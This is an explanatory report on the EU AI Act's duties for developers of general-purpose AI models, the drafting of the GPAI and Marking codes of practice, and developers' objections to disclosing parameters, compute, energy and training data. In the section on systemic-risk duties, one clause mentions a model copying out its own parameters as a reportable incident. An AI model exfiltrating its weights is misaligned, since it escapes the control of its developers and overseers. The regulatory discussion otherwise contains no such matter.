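# AI developers' objections to the EU AI Act's compliance burdens, and how regulators respond to feedback on draft rules

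## What do the EU rules require of AI model developers, and who writes the detail?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of AI practices, sets demanding requirements for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and medical devices, and places separate duties on companies that develop the large models behind chatbots and image generators. Those duties apply to developers that offer models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so OpenAI and Google in California are covered in the same way as Mistral AI in Paris.

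Developers have objected that parts of the Act cost too much to comply with or require things that nobody yet knows how to do. Much of the argument is about texts other than the Act. On most points the Act has only a sentence or two for model developers, and the detail is in codes of practice, guidelines and templates, many of which are published in draft for comment. Which of these texts a requirement appears in determines how firmly it binds a company and who can still change it.

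### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many products. The definition has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, set one in its July 2025 guidelines. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and the model can generate text, speech, images or video. This is a rule of thumb, with possible exceptions on either side of the threshold.

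A model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under the Act, a company that develops a language model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name is the model's provider, whether it sells access or supplies the model free in the course of business. A software firm that builds a CV-screening tool on the model is a downstream provider, and a bank that uses the tool to sort job applicants is a deployer.

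A company that adapts someone else's model rarely becomes its provider. The European Commission treats the company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^24, which is itself a very large training run. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

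### What every provider owes

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. In the current wording, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 53* in its online edition of the Act, a provider must produce:

- technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, for the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises these models) and national authorities to see on request;
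- information for downstream providers, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do and can meet their own duties, with protection for trade secrets;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting each rights reservation, a rightsholder's statement, often machine-readable, that forbids text and data mining of a work;
- a public summary of the content used for training, "sufficiently detailed" and in a format set by the AI Office.

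Annexes XI and XII to the Act list the minimum contents of the two sets of documentation. The Act has no such list for the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", but a developer cannot tell from that phrase whether to name every website it scraped or only the largest. This vagueness explains much of the later dispute over drafts. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

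Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare either set of documentation or appoint a representative. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for it. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still compulsory. The European Commission reasons that publishing a model's parameters does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on or how the developer dealt with copyright.

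### The extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55 adds further duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission interprets the reporting duty broadly, to cover cyberattacks on the model and leaks of its parameters, even when the model itself copies them out. The open-source relief does not apply to these models.

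A model enters this category if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, or if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The usual estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training run. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training procedure works out how to adjust it.

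For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimated compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on twice the data gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Two models of the same size and design can therefore fall into different legal categories. By the same formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches the lower threshold of 10^23 at about 17 trillion tokens.

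Providers may choose another method, for instance one based on which chips they used and for how long. If they train on synthetic data (text that another model produced) that is not public, the total includes the computation used to generate that data but not the computation used to train the other model.

The European Commission expects companies to make the estimate before a large training run begins. Once a model crosses 10^25, or its developer knows that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer can contest the classification with evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the duties apply in the meantime. Citing safety measures generally does not help the developer's case, because the Commission considers that safeguards reduce a risk the model still presents.

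The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 law that amended the Act, left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged, though it looks dated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the figure dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to adjust the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but lets the Commission decide when that is. An internal note from earlier in the year, summarised by LexisNexis in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Until the threshold is updated, growing training runs will bring companies well behind the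 leaders under Article 55 duties unless they persuade the Commission otherwise.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not models, but it covers most large model developers because they also run a chatbot or an image generator. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. If the system generates audio, images, video or text, the provider must also mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect where it came from. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which leaves room for argument about what is feasible.

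Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it from Article 50.

### Which texts bind, and how strongly

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal force | Use for model developers |
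|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | European Parliament and Council (the member states' governments), on a Commission proposal | Binding | Articles 50, 53 and 55 |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Binding; changes or supplements non-essential parts of the Act | Compute threshold; methods for measuring energy use |
| Implementing act | Commission, with a committee of member states | Binding; secures uniform application | Common rules on marking, if a code proves inadequate |
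| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; gives a presumption of conformity | Replaces reliance on a code once published |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding on companies | Who counts as a provider; how to count computation |
| Template | AI Office | Compulsory where the Act refers to it | Training-data summary |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, through a process the AI Office organises | Voluntary; a way to show compliance | GPAI Code and Marking Code |

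A document's legal status doesn't reliably show how much it matters in practice. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July, two weeks before the model duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain how the Commission interprets the law, and the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees can go to court, where judges have the final say on what the Act means, but few companies would choose to build a product that depends on winning such a case. Article 53 requires providers to follow the template for the training-data summary, even though it looks like a mere form.

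The duty to report energy use, for example, is spread across several of these texts. Annex XI requires providers to document their model's known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can set a measuring method by delegated act, but energy reporting became a lower priority for 2026, according to the internal note that LexisNexis described. Until such an act exists, practical guidance comes from a form in the voluntary code for general-purpose models. Companies that follow it estimate the figure when they do not know it, or record which information they lack.

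### Why general-purpose models got a code

EU product law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, but timing made that hard for general-purpose AI models. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and built it around systems with particular uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the rules for general-purpose models as a later addition to the negotiations, with a voluntary code to supply the detail. According to European Sources Online, Parliament took its negotiating position in June 2023 and reached agreement with the Council that December. The model duties were to apply from August 2025, about twenty months later.

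Standards were unlikely to be ready by then. The best evidence is that standards for the high-risk rules were still delayed in 2026, although those rules had been in the proposal from the start. The rules cover AI systems in areas the Act lists as sensitive, and AI used as a safety part of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, gives the delay in standards as one reason for postponing the rules. By contrast, under Article 56, independent experts could write a code for models in months, with model providers and other interested parties taking part.

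The result is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, or GPAI Code. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. A second code, the Marking Code of June 2026, covers parts of Article 50.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the GPAI Code is optional, but a company that declines must still meet every duty in the Act and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signatories can point to the code instead. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other routes would give, and lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon,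 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright in another way.

A code gives weaker protection than a standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a company had followed the code faithfully and still infringed the Act. Signatories probably still get some protection, because such a finding would be awkward for the Commission after it had called the code adequate.

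The same law removed the Commission's power under the original Act to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU, which would have made codes much stronger. The Commission can still set common rules for marking and labelling by implementing act if it judges a code in that area inadequate.

### Dates and fines

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
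| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the model duties; Article 50 applies |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty reaches generative systems already on sale before 2 August 2026; a new ban covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |

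Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A version released later under a new name may also have until then, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 101, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu in *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing a request for information, or withholding access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate, is itself grounds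 for a fine. Breaking a commitment in a code is not, though the Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets the amount.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could still face a fine of up to €15 million, three-quarters of its annual turnover, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The Act sets the same two figures for breaches of Article 50, but for smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two.

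## How does a company's comment reach the people who draft a code?

Thirteen outside experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the GPAI Code, so a developer that wanted a clause changed had to persuade them. The AI Office chose the experts, who worked unpaid and had to declare any interests that might affect their independence. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office organised the meetings and gave legal advice.

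The Act sets few rules for how a code is drafted. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to take part, while civil society, industry, academics and others may "support" the work. That difference in wording later became an argument for giving developers more access than anyone else.

### The call of July 2024

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and began looking for participants in the drafting. Anyone with an interest could answer the consultation, but the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-Up* (2024) set conditions for each group that wanted to join the drafting. Developers and other companies had to show existing or planned operations in the EU. Civil-society and rightsholder organisations had to have a presence in the EU and represent a wider group. The AI Office encouraged individual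 rightsholders to work through an association. Academics could join from anywhere, but only as individuals.

Nearly 1,000 participants attended the online kick-off on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. They could join any of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three covered models with systemic risk: how to identify and assess the risks, how to reduce them technically, and how a company should organise its internal controls.

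In each drafting round, the chairs also held workshops for developers only. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs would ask the developers guiding questions, such as questions about their consultation responses. The discussion followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

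The workshop's early date mattered because it allowed the discussion to inform the first draft. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists the consultation and this workshop as the draft's two sources. By then, other participants had sent in written answers, but developers had discussed the content with the chairs in a separate meeting.

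### Three drafts

| Draft | Published | Comments due | Days to comment | Days from deadline to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |

Each round combined a written survey with meetings. For the second draft, a company could submit its survey form until 15 January and attend working-group meetings between 13 and 17 January. Provider workshops were scheduled for the following week, and a plenary to summarise for all participants was scheduled for 27 January. Developers could therefore still argue their case to the chairs after the survey had closed. In the third round, the workshops came in the week before the survey deadline instead.

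The chairs also met national experts from the AI Board and members of the European Parliament. A company could therefore take its objections to a national ministry and hope that the government would raise them with the chairs. Microsoft and Google both sent lobby papers on the draft code to member states.

The consultation received 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft received 354, and the survey on the second received 336. Many must have been long, since the text covered topics from web crawling to the theft of model parameters. The chairs had three weeks to read the 354 submissions on the first draft and produce a second, which meant reading about 17 a day, including weekends.

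The chairs acknowledged the strain in their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They warned that a suggestion they had taken up might not survive into the final code, and that they might not yet have got to passages that were unchanged. A developer whose objection seemed to have had no effect in December could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it, postponed it or not reached it.

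### What the chairs owed a commenter

The call said the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" submissions, moderate the discussions and get a text drafted. They were to take account of the submissions in the final code wherever they could, provided that it still implemented the Act convincingly. The call did not oblige the chairs to answer a comment or explain why they had rejected it.

The chairs explained their reasons in general terms. Each draft opened with a statement and a list of drafting principles, such as proportionality to the risk and to the size of the company. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also included open questions to show where the chairs were undecided. In the second draft, they said they wanted to convey their reasoning through the text of the code itself. For the third, they added a website with an explainer and two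 sets of frequently asked questions.

Such explanations could be incomplete, as they were for the key performance indicators, which were meant for checking whether a company had carried out a measure. The chairs promised these indicators in the first draft, then included preliminary examples in the second and asked for comments. In the drafting plan of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they announced that they had removed the indicators and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. They did not explain there who had objected or which argument had convinced them. Developers had an obvious interest in the change, but the chairs were also trying to simplify a long document, and either could have been the reason.

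There is no published comment-by-comment reply for the GPAI Code. The best evidence of what the Commission holds internally comes from a document request that a researcher made in December 2025 on the public platform AsktheEU. He asked for, among other things, any notes or briefs containing the survey results, wording that would probably have covered any table of replies. In February 2026 he narrowed the request, working from the Commission's own list of the types of document it held. The narrowed request covers the submissions, lists of participants, minutes of five workshops and about eight reports on the project's progress and contract, but mentions no replies to comments. The Commission later sent him files in several batches, so outsiders can study at least part of what participants wrote, but they have to infer the chairs' answers from the next draft.

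### From the last comments to the final text

After 30 March 2025 there was no further draft for all participants to comment on. The chairs missed the 2 May deadline for the code by more than two months. This was the longest stretch of the drafting, and less is known about it than about any other.

Developers still had contact with the Commission during this time. In late June, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign* that the AI Office would hold a workshop for companies on the final code and the "benefits of signing". A timeline by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists an AI Board meeting, a provider workshop and a closing event between 30 June and 3 July, a week before the code's publication.

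Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) go further in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, writing that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Both were well placed to hear of such meetings, since Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until he retired in 2025 and Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a policy organisation. But they were writing an opinion article in favour of a stricter code, and they do not say which companies saw the text or when. If their account is right, those companies could comment on wording that nearly 1,000 other participants had not seen.

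The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties for models began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board then had to assess whether the code was adequate. The assessment came too late for objections to single clauses, as a dispute over energy reporting showed. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued in a letter that the code let firms avoid disclosing energy data that the Act requires, and he wanted the Commission to correct this in its assessment (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

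The Commission says it can only accept or reject a code as a whole. It told this to a member of the European Parliament who had raised the energy problem and then complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), she asks the Commission to explain why it cannot assess individual elements. If the Commission is right, the chairs' last edit is in practice the last chance to change a clause, because hardly anyone would reject a whole code over one exemption.

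### Who was in the room

The provider workshops became the most disputed part of the procedure. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that developers had "structural advantages" from early on. It reported that nearly 400 organisations participated. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, so the list must have had a little over thirty names. About 350 other organisations had no access to these meetings.

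In the larger meetings, those organisations had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool in which participants vote for the questions they want answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, and sources told the investigators that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. To speak, they had to apply for a slot, and the deadline could fall before they received the document under discussion. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the same kind of meeting more favourably, mentioning verbal feedback, questions to the chairs and interactive polls. The two accounts are compatible if a few participants got to speak and the rest watched.

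Civil-society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. At that workshop, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible, Dinah van der Geest of the human-rights organisation Article 19 told the investigators. The Commission's timetable listed the fourth workshops for providers in the same round.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were indeed outnumbered, with some thirty companies among nearly 400 organisations, or about 8 per cent. This put them at a disadvantage on Slido, where votes decided which questions came up. But the call asked the chairs to weigh submissions and did not provide for a vote on the text, so how long and in how much detail a participant could talk to the chairs probably mattered more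 than numbers.

There is a reasonable case for holding separate workshops for developers. Only they have to carry out the code, and they can refuse to sign it. The drafters also needed information about training and testing models that companies will not discuss in front of competitors' customers and several hundred strangers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers direct access in return.

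The Commission chose a weaker defence. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and maintained that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which offered developers workshops "in addition to" the meetings open to everyone. Late in the process, the chairs tried to reduce the gap by planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced in March 2025.

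The investigation comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. It relied on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. The interviewees it quotes come from non-profit groups, a writers' association and academia, while the developers' views appear only through their papers and a record of Google's meeting. The Commission had not answered the investigators' questions by publication. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) supports the criticism, but the council is not an independent source, because the investigation quotes two of its officers.

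None of this affects the main finding, because the Commission itself had announced the closed workshops. The claim about minutes is less certain. The investigators' sources said that the AI Office had not shared minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, despite promising several times to do so. The 2026 document request shows that the Commission holds minutes of five workshops, but it doesn't show who received them. The investigators also concluded, partly from matching wording in lobby papers, that privileged access had weakened the code, but unequal access alone cannot establish that.

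### The consultants who handled the comments

Because each round drew hundreds of submissions, who read them first also matters. The AI Office hired a consortium to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Its call for contractors described the work as logistical and administrative, and gave "consolidating inputs" as an example. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consortium prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments that went into the drafting.

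All three had business ties to developers. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

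Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported their argument that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might affect the work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he found them politically problematic.

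The investigators give no example of a summary that distorted or omitted a comment, so their objection is to the arrangement itself. Wavestone would not say which tasks it had carried out. Comparing the contractors' summaries with the original submissions would test whether the arrangement did any harm.

### What changed for the Marking Code

The AI Office used much the same procedure for its second code. In September 2025 it published a call for participants alongside a public consultation, which drew 187 submissions. It again appointed independent experts, six this time, to lead two working groups. One group covered how providers mark AI-generated content, and the other covered how deployers label it. The second code went through two drafts before the final text, compared with three for the first code. Participants had 37 days to comment on the first draft, published on 17 December 2025,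 and 25 days on the second, published on 5 March 2026.

Three workshops for the new code, held on 17 and 18 November 2025, brought together providers, makers of detection tools, industry associations, civil society and researchers. The chairs' accounts of the process mention no workshops reserved for developers. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) includes public downloads of the minutes of all three workshops and the list of participants. In the GPAI procedure, the AI Office had promised minutes only to participants, and the secretary general of the European Writers' Council said that she had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received one. Criticism of the first code may have prompted these changes, but the new code also affects a wider group, since it applies to broadcasters and advertisers that publish deepfakes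 as well as to the companies whose systems generate them.

The chairs also requested technical advice on specific problems they had not solved, such as how to mark software code or very short texts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025, *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A developer that considered a measure unworkable could therefore see on which problems the drafters wanted evidence.

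The drafters' explanations became somewhat easier to follow with the second draft. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) state that they made measures voluntary wherever they found that the first draft went beyond the Act. They left disputes about definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) briefly summarizes what had changed since December, including measures that had become optional or been removed. Neither document links a change to a particular submission.

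The final Marking Code came out on 10 June 2026, 53 days before Article 50 applied. That gave companies about a month more than developers had with the GPAI Code.

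## Which disclosures about models and training data did developers contest?

Many of the objections to the GPAI Code concerned information that developers would have to disclose. The second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, included a table several pages long listing what signatories had to record about each model, from its number of parameters to the location of the people who labelled its data. Some entries were for the AI Office and national authorities on request, some for downstream providers, and some for both. The chairs encouraged companies to consider publishing the information but did not require it.

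A company that says it cannot disclose something may mean that nobody recorded the information, that measuring it is expensive or lacks an agreed method, or that the company has the information and wants to keep it secret. The first two objections are technical. The third is commercial and can be just as serious, but a regulator can often address it by limiting who sees the information.

### A paper in the German lobby register

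*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper, raises most of the disputed points. It is in Germany's lobby register, a public database of papers that companies send to the federal parliament and government. The paper names no author, but its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), identifies the filer as Google Germany GmbH, which sent the paper to the Federal Ministry of Finance on 17 February 2025. The paper comments on the second draft of the code. It was in the register by 31 March, after the third draft had come out.

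Google objected to "granular parameter counts" and to detailed disclosure of training infrastructure and its energy use. It called these requirements disproportionate and said they would create security vulnerabilities. It recommended "bands or categories" instead of precise counts. It also feared that disclosing information about training data would expose trade secrets. It described only the planned template for the training-data summary as "technically infeasible", giving one example: when the data for earlier models had been collected.

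### Parameter counts

The second draft required developers to tell authorities and downstream providers a model's total number of parameters and the number active during inference, when the model is answering a request. The two numbers differ for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Developers objected to the loss of secrecy rather than the work involved, since they choose a model's size before training it and can easily find both numbers.

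The active count is the more revealing of the two. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so a rival that knows the count can estimate what the developer spends on computation and how far it could cut its prices. The chairs' request for the active count also went beyond the Act, because Annexes XI and XII require the number of parameters but do not mention active parameters separately.

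The third draft that the European Commission published dropped the active parameter count. The chairs had replaced the table with a Model Documentation Form, which had fields for both the exact total number of parameters and one of eight ranges. The final form keeps both fields, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) specifies who receives which.

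Suppose a developer trains a model with 73 billion parameters on 5.2 trillion tokens, using Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. The usual estimate of training computation gives

6 × 7.3 × 10^10 × 5.2 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

At about 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip, the training run takes some 70,000 chip-days. The developer would fill in the form as follows:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
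|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 7.3 × 10^10 | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Size of training data | 5.2 × 10^12 tokens | 5 × 10^12 tokens | Nothing |
| Training computation | 2.3 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Training time | 60 days; 7 × 10^4 H100 days | 1–3 months | Nothing |

Downstream providers and national authorities therefore get the bands Google wanted, while the AI Office still gets the exact count. Downstream providers receive their information without asking. The AI Office must request its information, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks. National authorities must go through the AI Office.

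A national authority can estimate the model's parameter count more precisely than the range alone allows. The form also includes the computation that the model uses in a benchmark task, to two significant figures, and national authorities can obtain that figure too. If the task is to generate 100,000 tokens, the example model needs about 2 × 7.3 × 10^10 × 10^5 operations, or 1.5 × 10^16. Dividing this by 2 × 10^5 gives 75 billion parameters, close to the true 73 billion. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the same division gives roughly the active count, which the chairs had deleted.

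Downstream providers do not receive the benchmark figure, so the range does hide the exact parameter count from them. This is probably the protection that matters most to developers, because a large developer has thousands of business customers, some of which may build competing models, and could hardly keep a number secret among so many. The customers lose little, since those that run a model on their own servers can count the parameters in its files, and those that use it over the internet rarely need a precise number. The ranges are least informative for the largest models, because the top range is "more than one trillion".

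Google's security argument is weaker here. Its paper does not explain how knowing a model's parameter count would help an attacker.

### Training computation and hardware

The second draft required developers to report the number and type of chips, the length of the training run and the total computation, but only to the authorities. Developers already have to estimate the computation to know whether a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. They have these figures, and their reason for withholding them is again commercial.

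The chairs later removed the number of chips as a separate item, but the AI Office can still work out the average number because the final form includes both calendar days and chip-days. In the example, 70,000 chip-days over 60 days means about 1,200 chips.

Reporting the computation used during inference posed a real technical difficulty. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another paper in the German register that names no author in its text, warned that authorities could misinterpret the figures because there were no standard methods for tracking and reporting them. Oliver and Bommasani's form lets each provider choose a task and describe it, together with the hardware. An official can understand one company's figure but cannot safely compare it with another's unless both chose the same task. The Commission would have to set a common method in a delegated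 act.

The same paper called two further items trade secrets: how a model's architecture departs from standard practice, and details of "each step or stage" of training. The final form has only a general description of the architecture, with a recommended length of 20 words, and a short account of the main design choices. The additional documentation for models with systemic risk is in the safety and security chapter. The objection about training had less success. The recommended length of the training description grew from 200 words in the third draft to 400 in the final form, partly because the description absorbed another item, though only authorities can see it.

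### Energy use

Annex XI requires only a known or estimated figure for energy consumption. The second draft would also have required developers to tell the authorities who owned the training hardware, where it was, what mix of energy sources powered it and how much carbon the training had emitted. Google's security argument is stronger here, since an intruder or saboteur could use the hardware's location. By the third draft, the chairs had cut all four additional requirements and kept the consumption figure.

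Measuring that figure is a technical problem for some developers, although Google's paper did not raise it. A company with its own data centres can read its meters. One that rents chips may need its cloud supplier to say how much electricity the servers and the cooling used. A rough estimate is still fairly easy. An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, so the 70,000 chip-days in the example correspond to

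70,000 × 24 × 0.7 ≈ 1,200,000 kilowatt-hours, or 1,200 megawatt-hours,

before cooling and other equipment. The Act permits this kind of shortcut. As the Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* page explains, a provider that does not know the consumption can base the figure on the computational resources used. The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's network regulator.

The final form nevertheless lets a provider enter "N/A", and name the type of information it lacks, if a compute or hardware provider has withheld critical information. Sergey Lagodinsky's letter described this exemption as a "last-minute loophole", Bertuzzi reported. "Last-minute" is only partly right. The third draft's line on measurement methods already provided for developers that could not make an estimate, and the final edit added the explicit instruction to write "N/A". Lagodinsky's legal point is stronger. A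 developer that can report its chip-days to the AI Office can nearly always produce some estimate, so very few should need the exemption.

Energy use after training is harder to determine because the same model consumes different amounts depending on the chips, the cooling and how many requests the operator processes together. The chairs therefore limited this part of the form to the benchmark computation described above, noting in a footnote that energy use during inference depends on more than the model.

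### Where the data came from and what was done to it

The second draft contained its most detailed requests in the section on data. Developers had to list each way they acquired data, such as web crawling, licensing or generating synthetic data, and give the period of collection for each. For the authorities alone, they also had to state:

- what share of the data came from each method and source;
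- which crawlers they had used, who operated them and when;
- which organisations managed the people who created or labelled data, how many people that involved and where they were;
- which AI models had generated synthetic data;
- how they dealt with abuse imagery, personal data, bias and copyrighted material in the data.

Google complained that the draft covered methods of acquiring and processing data, "not just what data was used", and that this risked exposing trade secrets. The argument is convincing for some of these items, because developers with similar model designs compete largely on how they select, clean and combine data. Disclosing the share from each source would give competitors much of the information they need to copy the mix.

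For older datasets, records of the collection periods may not exist. A developer may have downloaded a dataset that someone else assembled from still older ones, and if nobody kept the original dates, the developer cannot recover them. New data should cause fewer problems, since a crawler can record when it fetches each page.

In the final form, developers tick boxes for the types and origins of their data and describe in up to about 300 words how they obtained and selected it. The form drops the shares, collection periods, crawler details, staffing numbers and the line on copyrighted material. But developers must still describe how they processed the data and how they looked for illegal content and bias, so Google did not get the narrower question it wanted. Downstream providers also receive the description of processing and the tick-box answers.

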